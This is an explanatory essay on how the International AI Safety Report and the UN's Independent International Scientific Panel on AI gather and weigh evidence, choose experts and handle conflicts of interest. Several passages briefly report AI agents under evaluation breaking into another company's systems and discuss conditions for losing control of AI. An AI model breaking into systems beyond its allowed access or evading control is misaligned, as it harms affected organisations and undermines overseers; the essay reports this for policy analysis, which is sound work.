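# Synthesising scientific evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers: methods and limits

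## What a scientific assessment of AI is and who writes them

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research and judge what it supports, for readers who must make decisions. Governments have used such reports in climate policy for decades, and since 2023 they have also requested them on artificial intelligence. The two main series are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the Safety Report, which had full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN Panel has 40 members and was established by a General Assembly resolution in August 2025. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes a slower effort, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence,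 which puts 12 standing questions to an expert committee every five years. Its third report came out in 2026.

### What the experts assess

Both bodies write chiefly about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systems for one specific function or domain, and the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. The term covers more than chatbots, and a reader who equates the two will misread some of the findings. For example, the Safety Report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because a model with that training also helps to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules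 bind to them.

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The systems the term covers change, so old findings about frontier AI may not apply to current systems. The February 2026 edition lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its examples of language systems, so its statements about "leading systems" concern models of roughly that generation. Anyone who repeats such a statement a year later should check which models the underlying studies tested.

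### What an assessment is not

In primary research, scientists produce new data, for example by running tests, surveying workers or recording incidents. Assessment writers read many such studies and judge how far the combined evidence supports a general statement. They also draw on system cards, which are developers' own published reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Sometimes a system card is the only source on a new model, but it covers a single product and comes from the company that sells it. Policy advice ends in recommendations, which assessments are supposed to leave to their readers.

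The UN has set up separate bodies to recommend policy and to synthesise evidence. Its High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which sat from 2023 to 2024, recommended new institutions. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI synthesises existing research and, according to its *FAQ*, will not set rules or prescribe policy. Secretary-General António Guterres contrasted the Advisory Body with the Panel when he told the Panel's members at their first meeting: "Their work was policy-oriented. Yours is scientific" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

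Both bodies stray slightly over these borders. The 2026 Safety Report contains capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which are new material. The UN Panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", yet it writes that "proactive investment is needed" where current systems leave out much of the world's languages and cultures. Evidence can establish that models serve some languages badly, but it is a further judgement that somebody ought to pay to change this. Most readers will share that judgement and so may not notice it, though words like "needed" and "should" can help them spot it.

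Press material needs more careful reading. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched the *Preliminary Report*, its press release included an appeal from Guterres to all leaders to act together "and without delay". Guterres is not a member of the panel and his appeal is not one of its findings, but someone who reads only the release could easily mistake it for one.

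### The evidence dilemma

Governments want these reports because AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: they may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

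To learn whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, researchers can run an uplift study, which measures how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task, often a dangerous one. Such a study needs participants and time, and a release schedule may not allow for either. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out from their tests that new models would give novices meaningful help, so they released those models with additional safeguards. If later experiments show little uplift, the safeguards will have brought little benefit for the effort, but if they show a lot, waiting for clear evidence would have been reckless.

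The UN Panel uses the same term somewhat differently. It says that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". This describes the risk of waiting but not the risk of acting too soon, so it is hardly a dilemma and reads more like an argument for early action. The Safety Report's wording is better because it includes both risks, however much evidence one thinks a government needs (a question on which researchers disagree). An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, but it can reduce it by stating what researchers know as concretely as possible and marking what they do not. Bengio and colleagues focused their second edition on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited.

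### How the two series came about

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where world leaders mandated a shared evidence base on advanced AI. According to the report's press office, the UK Government commissioned it and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim report appeared in May 2024, the month of the follow-up summit in Seoul, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before the summit in Paris.

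A year between editions proved long, so two shorter Key Updates were published in between. The October 2025 update covered reasoning models and new difficulties in monitoring and controlling AI systems, according to the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*. The November 2025 update covered risk management. When releasing it, the International AI Safety Report team noted that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' practical effect remained uncertain. The International AI Safety Report (2026) team published the second full edition on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India.

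The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The writers dropped these topics partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work, so a topic's absence does not mean they found that the risk had shrunk.

The UN series began in September 2024, when the High-Level Advisory Body proposed a group of AI scientists modelled on the UN's climate panel (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). Member States wrote the idea into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, that same month, and the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). They first met on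 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

The *Preliminary Report* followed on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that meeting, in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of governments in Geneva. The first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight) being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, which, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, will take place in New York in May 2027.

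Governments have kept asking for more of this kind of work. At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, Guterres said countries need comparable assessments and common terminology (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

The two series have separate origins, but some of the same people work on both. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Agreement between the two series is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent assessments would be.

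### The climate panel as model

In 2024, the UN experts had in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its authors review the published literature on the climate, the effects of warming and possible responses, and report the state of knowledge in cycles of several years. The IPCC does no research of its own. In the sixth cycle, from 2015 to 2023, more than 700 authors and thousands of expert reviewers worked through tens of thousands of articles to produce three main reports, a synthesis and several special reports. Governments that disagree about who should cut emissions can still use these texts as a shared factual basis for negotiation, and advocates of an AI panel hoped for the same. The phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" also comes from the IPCC. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries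 in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the climate and biodiversity bodies show what can be achieved by balancing scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that institutions lose their authority when they lose that balance.

The analogy with climate assessment fits the institution better than the subject. Climate scientists study a system whose laws stay the same throughout a reporting cycle, whereas AI changes within months. Much of the evidence for this comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the UN Panel. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it rose from 19%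 in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. What such scores show about ability is a separate question, but an assessment on an eight-year cycle could not have kept up with them.

Even a yearly cycle leaves gaps. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September, Bengio wrote in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions for such a loss had all come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Part of this difference is probably a real reversal, but the two documents also define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no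 clear path to regaining it. The UN brief sets a lower bar, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The summer incident doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, because people did stop the agents. Comparing the dates of their evidence and the meaning of their terms helps show whether two assessments really contradict each other.

AI also differs from climate science in who owns the evidence. Public agencies run many of the weather stations and satellites that climate scientists rely on, and outsiders can check much of the data. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN Panel, and they know things about those models that nobody else does. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues add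 that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. AI should be easier to study in one respect, because evaluators can run the same model a thousand times under different conditions, whereas climate scientists have only one Earth to observe. But evaluators can do this only to the extent that developers give them access.

AI forecasts also have less theory behind them than climate forecasts. A climate modeller can use the physics of radiation and heat to estimate the temperature in 2050 under a given path of emissions. The emissions themselves are hard to foresee, but the step from emissions to warming rests on well-tested theory. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting which tasks a model will be able to do from the computing power and data that go into it, so forecasters extrapolate from past trends. Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes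 emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

Assessments often cite the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Going from half-hour to eight-hour tasks takes four doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate and 28 at the slower. If the rate holds, the panel writes, agents will soon complete work that takes programmers days or weeks, but no theory predicts whether it will hold. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

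### The steps of an assessment

Panels go back and forth between tasks, but the work has a rough order, and mistakes in early tasks affect later ones. If a panel does not collect the studies that contradict a finding, the finding will be unreliable however carefully the panel states its certainty.

1. Governments or a chair choose the experts and settle who controls the text.
2. The experts fix the scope and collect evidence up to a cut-off date, after which they admit nothing new.
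3. They work out what test scores support about the capabilities of AI systems.
4. They judge the evidence of harm and risk, from recorded incidents to laboratory experiments.
5. They grade how certain each finding is and choose words for it.
6. They report where experts disagree, and why.
7. They report forecasts and scenarios.
8. They keep the text current as new models and studies appear.
9. They present the findings to governments.

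## Choosing the panel and deciding who controls the text

Before anyone reads a study, someone has to decide who will write the assessment and who may change the text. The IPCC, the Safety Report and the UN Panel all rely on outside experts and are presented as independent, but they differ most in who controls the final text.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes people | Governments and organisations | The chair looks for writers; governments nominate advisers | Individuals answer an open call; governments may also nominate |
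| Who chooses them | A bureau of experts | The chair chooses the writers | The Secretary-General lists 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who drafts | Authors in three working groups | More than 30 writers | The 40 members, with three drafting staff |
| Who reviews | Outside experts and governments, in several rounds | Outside specialists, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | The members; wider consultation follows publication |
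| Who has the last word | Governments, line by line, on the summary | The chair and the writers | The members |

### How the three designs work

Governments take part in an IPCC report at the beginning and at the end. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), governments and organisations nominate experts using a standard set of papers, and a bureau selects the report's authors for their expertise and for a balance of region, gender, institution and discipline. They try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Outside experts comment on the drafts, and governments also comment in the later rounds.

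Delegates then meet, usually for a week or more, to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials read. They go through it sentence by sentence and propose changes, while the authors check that the new wording still agrees with the underlying chapters. A sentence passes once no government objects. Governments accept the full report, which can exceed a thousand pages, as a whole rather than sentence by sentence.

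As chair, Bengio has far more power over the Safety Report than an IPCC chair has over a summary. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the first report, under which the chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and settles the wording. Each country at the Bletchley summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. The chair and the secretariat look for wording that all the nominees can accept. If they fail, the chair decides, and nominees who still disagree may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

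Bengio and colleagues write that, for the second edition, the writers, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and the nominees gave "technical feedback only". Under the 2024 rules, the chair would decide if he and his writers disagreed about a sentence, but the newer wording does not specify who would.

The nominees on the July 2025 list of *International AI Safety Report* panel members include professors from Brazil, China and India, as well as France's national coordinator for AI, an adviser at the European AI Office and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Some can judge whether the writers have read a study correctly. Others are probably better placed to warn the chair about what their government will dislike. Since the chair may overrule them all, the mix of members matters less than it would in the IPCC. Ministers get a few pages of their own, and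 in his foreword to the 2026 edition the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls fair access to computing power and data "essential". This is his policy position, so readers shouldn't quote it as a finding.

The UN Panel has no government reviewers. Its open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates for expertise and balance, with no more than two of any nationality, and considered government nominations. The members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. According to the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's findings do not need UN review or approval. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on substance and to the university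 only on administration.

This design is weak on outside review. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it wrote its first report, of July 2026, through a three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings, with wider consultation of external experts to follow publication. The Safety Report's writers, by contrast, sent early drafts to outside specialists and then a consolidated draft to the nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society. A sentence in the UN Panel's report has therefore probably had fewer critical readers than one in the Safety Report.

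### What line-by-line approval does to a text

Outsiders can see what governments change in an IPCC summary by comparing it with the authors' published chapters. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates approving the summary on mitigation removed figures that sorted countries' greenhouse gas emissions by income group. Some middle-income countries feared that the grouping would count against them in climate negotiations. The figures survived in the longer documents, which few ministers read. Robert Stavins, an economist who had coordinated the chapter on international cooperation, later complained publicly that governments had cut about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Any delegation could hold up a sentence it disliked, so the authors could keep only sentences that no delegation opposed.

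An earlier case supports the procedure. In Madrid in November 1995, delegates argued at length over which adjective should describe the human influence on climate, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker language. The delegates settled on "discernible". The word is cautious, but because governments had accepted it themselves, they could not easily dispute the finding when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

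So line-by-line approval makes a report somewhat less candid but strengthens governments' commitment to it. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the subject. Few governments would have reason to strike out a sentence about error rates in medical chatbots. The UN Panel's report, however, contains an estimate that the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%. It also warns that the concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". The percentages might get through an approval session with both governments present, but the warning seems very unlikely to.

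By Bommasani's count, the IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, and drafting and review took up most of that time. An approval session lasts days, so speed is a weaker objection to line-by-line approval than that record suggests. However, a session needs a date that suits every government, and the text is hard to reopen afterwards. Such a rule would have made it difficult to produce the Safety Report's two Key Updates and the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident.

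The Safety Report's writers avoid these delays, but they cannot claim that governments have accepted their findings. Bommasani, who later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, writes that the first report had "the endorsement of 30 nations". This is too strong. Each nation had nominated someone to comment on the text, but Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. When a press release or speech describes a country as "backing" the Safety Report, readers can infer only that the country took part in the process.

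A chair with final authority can also skew a report without government involvement. Bengio, who appoints the writers, has warned publicly for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The 2024 rules call for a breadth of views but don't specify how to measure it. For the 2026 edition, he recruited people who disagree with him. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists known for doubting predictions of imminent catastrophe. The senior advisers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share much of Bengio's worry. This range of views is a strength of the edition, but another chair could choose a much narrower group under the same rules.

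The UN Panel spreads authority among 40 people and two elected co-chairs, which protects the text better against one person's opinions. It also makes the rule for settling disputes more important, since nobody has a clear right to end an argument. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. Without published procedures, an outsider can't tell whether nearly all members agreed with a sentence in the report or a few persistent members got it included.

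### The United States and the two panels

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). It voted on the members only because the United States asked for a recorded vote. Six months earlier, it had created the panel without a vote by adopting the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

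The US representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The panel had not yet published any findings, so her objection was to the institution itself. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, alongside Russia and China. The majority was overwhelming among those who voted, but it amounted to about 60% of the Assembly's 193 members, since 72 neither voted nor abstained.

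Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing that person's alleged links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not oppose one appointment without withholding support from the other 39. Mexico's representative also regretted that the vote covered the whole list. A single vote avoids 40 separate disputes, but it also means that governments never examine any candidate's conflicts of interest individually.

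The United States left the Safety Report more quietly. On 4 July 2025 the list of advisory panel members still named Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, as the US nominee. In November, the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still referred to representatives from 30 countries. The February 2026 edition's list of nominating countries omits the United States. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the number as 29. The report itself refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct if the EU, the OECD and the UN are included, but does not show that a country had left.

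According to Bengio, US officials commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. This suggests that the US withdrew its support late, probably between the November update and publication on 3 February, although the phrase "30 countries" in November may have been carried over from earlier documents.

It is unclear why the United States left. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about it, and Bengio's account does not settle whether the contents were the problem. A general retreat from international bodies seems more likely, though the evidence for this is indirect. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. A year earlier, at the Paris AI summit, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. If the 2024 procedures still applied,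 a government that disliked only certain passages could also have asked for a dissenting footnote instead of leaving.

The departure changed little about how the report was made. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley still helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed it. The UN Panel likewise has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, despite their government's vote. The departure will probably matter more in Washington, because nominees are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, no longer has one. Bengio and his writers could publish without the United States, whereas the IPCC's approval rule lets an unwilling government weaken or delay a text.

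### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone's job, money or reputation gives them a reason to prefer one finding over another, whether or not they act on it. AI panels constantly face such conflicts because companies employ so many of the people who understand frontier AI.

The Safety Report keeps companies out of the writing, and none of the 2026 writers lists a frontier developer as an employer. Eighteen organisations, including the large American developers, are listed as industry reviewers, and the writers decide which of their comments to accept. The labels on these lists do not always show industry ties, however. Japan's nominee to the advisory panel in July 2025 was the chief technology officer of Sony Group, and the civil society reviewers in 2026 include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five of the reviewing organisations, including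 SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had a member of staff among the writers. The reviewers are therefore less independent of the writers than two separate lists would suggest, though this does not mean that anybody reviewed their own chapter.

A list of reviewers does not show how each one influenced the text. The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts with the authors' replies, so anyone can look up what an oil-producing state or an environmental group asked for and whether the authors agreed. The contributor pages of the Safety Report list the companies that commented, but not the changes they requested. If OpenAI asked for a softer sentence about its own safeguards, a reader could not find that out from those pages.

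People from the private sector can be full members of the UN Panel, with a say over every sentence. The FAQ says members come from academia, civil society, the technical community and the private sector. Members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. But the list at the front of the July report gives only each member's name and country, so a reader who wants to know which members work for AI companies has to look up all 40.

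The secretariat may also have an interest in what a report says. The Safety Report's secretariat is divided between the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint, collates the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Its staff can therefore influence the text without formal authority over it, for example by how they condense thirty sets of comments into one list of requests. The Institute also tests frontier models itself, so it has a stake in what the writers conclude about such tests. Bengio, the chair, founded Mila, so its staff are not an obvious check on him.

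In 2025 the UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they choose a suitable international home for it (UK government, 2025). Until then, readers can compare how the writers treat the Institute's studies with how they treat other studies of the same question.

### The criticism of the UN Panel's independence

A week after the UN Panel's report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued on the website Tech Policy Press that the panel had not shown its independence from industry or states (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They object that the panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose the amounts, the conditions, or the split between money and help in kind. The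 panel also published no declarations of individual members' interests with the report, and its secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. The researchers add that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some prominent members, and that nobody has explained how the panel ranked its topics. They state that none of this is evidence of capture.

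Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether states filter what the panel publishes, as governments do with IPCC summaries, but the panel had already answered part of this question. The FAQ rules out UN review or approval, and the panel states in the report that it had full discretion over the content. States do try to influence the panel openly. At the appointment meeting, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the July report does give much space to countries' unequal capacity. But an honest panel could easily reach that subject through the evidence, and members can ignore such requests and publish without anyone's consent.

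The criticism about money and personal interests stands. If a government that paid 80% of the panel's costs withdrew, the work could end, and the members would know this while they wrote. The acknowledgement would look the same for a government that paid 5%, whose withdrawal would only be a nuisance. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution that created the panel, and Spain also offered to host the first in-person meeting and gave money or help in kind. Spain may simply be enthusiastic, but outsiders cannot judge how much the panel depends on it without knowing the amounts. Tucker and colleagues want pooled contributions, so that no government pays for a particular output, and a standing committee that can require members to withdraw from a subject.

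Disclosure to the UN protects the public only if somebody at the UN acts on it. Other bodies have gone further. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. The European Commission publishes declarations of interest and biographies for the experts on its AI scientific panel. Publication reduces members' privacy and may deter a few candidates, but the UN Panel had far more applicants than seats, so it could probably fill them without those candidates.

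The article shows why disclosure helps. It states at the foot of the page that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network. These connections make the criticism somewhat more credible, since they might have inclined the author and the publisher to be kinder.

### The case for people with inside knowledge

Barring anyone with ties to an AI company would avoid most of these conflicts, but the panel would lose people who have watched a model being trained or seen how a safeguard fails in daily use. Developers publish only part of what they know, and their engineers can often tell other panel members that a published figure is out of date or that a proposed explanation does not fit how the systems work.

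The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written while states were negotiating the panel's design, proposes as a compromise an industry advisory council with members from large developers, smaller firms and companies that deploy AI, and a second council for civil society. It would also admit experts with industry ties to the working groups, but at most three in each. The cap is sensible, though its effect depends on the size of the group, since three people would be a small minority in a group of twenty but half of a group of six.

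Inside knowledge is also of limited use to the panel because employees usually owe their company confidentiality. An engineer may know from unpublished tests that a sentence is wrong but be unable to explain why. The other members then have to take the objection on trust, even though the engineer's employer may benefit from the change. A written rule could address this by letting such members challenge a claim but not replace it with one based on evidence the others can't see.

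Reviewing seems the better role for most company staff. They can correct factual errors, and people without a stake in the company then decide what to do with the corrections. But reviewers see the report only after its outline and main claims are fixed. People will also trust this arrangement only if the panel publishes the reviewers' comments.

Handing the work to a scientific society would not solve the problem of industry influence. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should organise the search for scientific consensus on AI policy, because it can bring together researchers from the whole field. He concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and has industry people in its leadership, but believes it can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules mostly keep people from judging the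 work of their own colleagues and collaborators. They were not made for questions on which a whole industry shares an interest, such as whether governments should regulate it.

### People who serve on both bodies

At least four of the UN Panel's 40 members have also had a named role in the Safety Report: Bengio, Ludermir, Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to its advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee to the advisory panel at that time was Amandeep Gill, the under-secretary-general who now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

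Four out of 40 is a small overlap, but it is greatest at the top, where Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The overlap can help the two teams divide subjects between them, and people who have already written one such report know which claims drew justified complaints. But a mistaken assumption can also pass from one report to the other because nobody involved has reason to question it. If Bengio overrates a line of research, for instance, both reports may give it too much space. A reader who finds the same claim in both can look up the studies behind it, since agreement counts for more when the two teams relied on different studies than when they cite the same paper.

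## Setting the scope and collecting the evidence

Once appointed, a panel's members have to agree on what the report will cover. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropped four subjects that the 2025 edition had covered. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose a broader scope for its July 2026 report, which covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and discusses benefits as well as risks.

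| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own section | Key points and a two-page box |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Brief, mainly as an evidence gap |
| Jobs | Own section | Part of a section on the economy |
| Bias and privacy | Dropped | Covered under human rights |
| Environmental impacts | Dropped | One key point and one evidence gap |
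| Copyright | Dropped | Passing mentions |
| Children's rights | No section | Covered in two places |
| Military use | No section | Excluded by the General Assembly |

### What the choice of scope gains and hides

A narrow scope leaves more room for each subject. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues cover eight risks in about 50 pages, while the UN Panel covers seven domains in 18 pages, largely in bullet points. An official making a decision about cyberattacks will learn more from the Safety Report, but one who works on schools will find little in it.

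The word "emerging" only loosely describes the contents. The emerging risks include scams and intimate images made without consent, which people can produce with models well behind the frontier, but not bias, which the most capable models also show. Forewords can also give the wrong idea of what is covered. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the challenges it reviews, but the table of contents has no section on it.

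The two bodies also give little coverage to copyright and the environment. The Safety Report left wider concerns to the UN Panel, but the panel mentions copyright only in passing and gives the environment a few sentences. It may publish a brief on AI and the environment later. For now, a ministry that relies on both series will find almost nothing about whether developers may train models on copyrighted works, which is disputed in many countries.

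General Assembly resolution 79/325 imposed the panel's most important exclusion by limiting it to "the non-military domain". The panel takes this to rule out military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as well. The limit probably made it easier for governments to agree to create the panel. But armies can use the same models as criminals to find software flaws, and the panel can discuss only the criminal use. It lists the misuse of biological technology by non-state actors as an evidence gap, which does not imply that states are the smaller danger.

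### Two ways to gather studies

A systematic review starts from a written question, for example whether doctors who use an AI assistant diagnose more accurately than doctors who do not. Before reading any studies, the reviewers write a protocol that sets which databases they will search, which search terms they will use, and what a study must have to be included, such as a comparison group and real patients. Usually two people screen each study separately. The reviewers record how many studies they found, how many they rejected and why. Another team can then repeat the search and see whether the reviewers overlooked a missing study or excluded it on purpose. Medicine relies heavily on this method because doctors once had no good way to tell whether a reviewer had picked the trials that suited his view.

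In an expert narrative review, people who know a field cite what they consider important. They can work quickly and put a laboratory experiment, a law and an incident report side by side, which is difficult under a fixed protocol. But if a study is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the authors judged it poor, never saw it, or disliked its result.

Both AI panels appear to write narrative reviews. The UN Panel lists 386 references and describes its meetings, but it names no databases, search terms or rules for inclusion. Bengio and colleagues explain who wrote and reviewed the Safety Report and how the writers handled comments, but they mention no search protocol there. The report's many outside reviewers make it more likely that someone noticed an important omission.

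Writers of a narrative review can be expected to cite work they know, including their own, and at least eight of the UN Panel's 40 members appear as authors in its reference list. This matters when a claim rests on a member's work alone. The panel writes that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" from an AI tool that supports clinicians. The reference is a single preprint (a paper posted before peer review), and its first author, Bilal Mateen, sits on the panel. He may know the subject better than any other member, but the text should have said that the study was his.

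Systematically reviewing everything these reports cover would be impractical. A systematic review of a single question often takes more than a year, and the UN Panel had less than four months for its whole report. The panel could still run a documented search on a few disputed questions, such as the effect of AI on young workers' jobs, and mark those findings as better supported. AI may reduce the work involved. The panel reports that AI assistance cut the work of screening studies by roughly 60% in some settings, though its source is one article in a dentistry journal.

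### Preprints, blog posts and system cards

Medical reviews can often rely mainly on peer-reviewed trials, but an AI panel that excluded grey literature (material published outside journals and academic publishers) would mostly describe models that people no longer use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its first study of time horizons as a blog post in March 2025. The UN Panel dates the version in conference proceedings to 2026, so a panel that waited for peer review would have learned about one of the most cited trends in the field a year late.

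More than 40 of the UN Panel's references are preprints, and others are company announcements, blog posts and newspaper articles. Excluding them would give readers only limited protection, because peer reviewers at AI conferences rarely rerun experiments. It makes more sense to include grey literature and label it. The January 2025 Safety Report put an asterisk beside references published by an AI company, and beside preprints with at least half of their authors at such companies. The UN Panel's list has no such mark, so the Panel's section on health and education cites a randomised trial of breast screening in The Lancet and an item from the trade press in the same way, as plain numbers in brackets.

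### What only developers know

The company that built a frontier model often has the best evidence about it. The developer knows what data went into training, which tests it ran but did not publish, and how people use the product. It can also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. Some researchers try to detect dishonest answers from these numbers, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them access to the activations. Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it cannot see how people use the downloaded copies.

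Much of what developers disclose is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and note that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. Legal duties to disclose help a regulator more than they help an outside panel. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but does not require them to publish it. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, but the developers write these documents themselves. The UN Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard.

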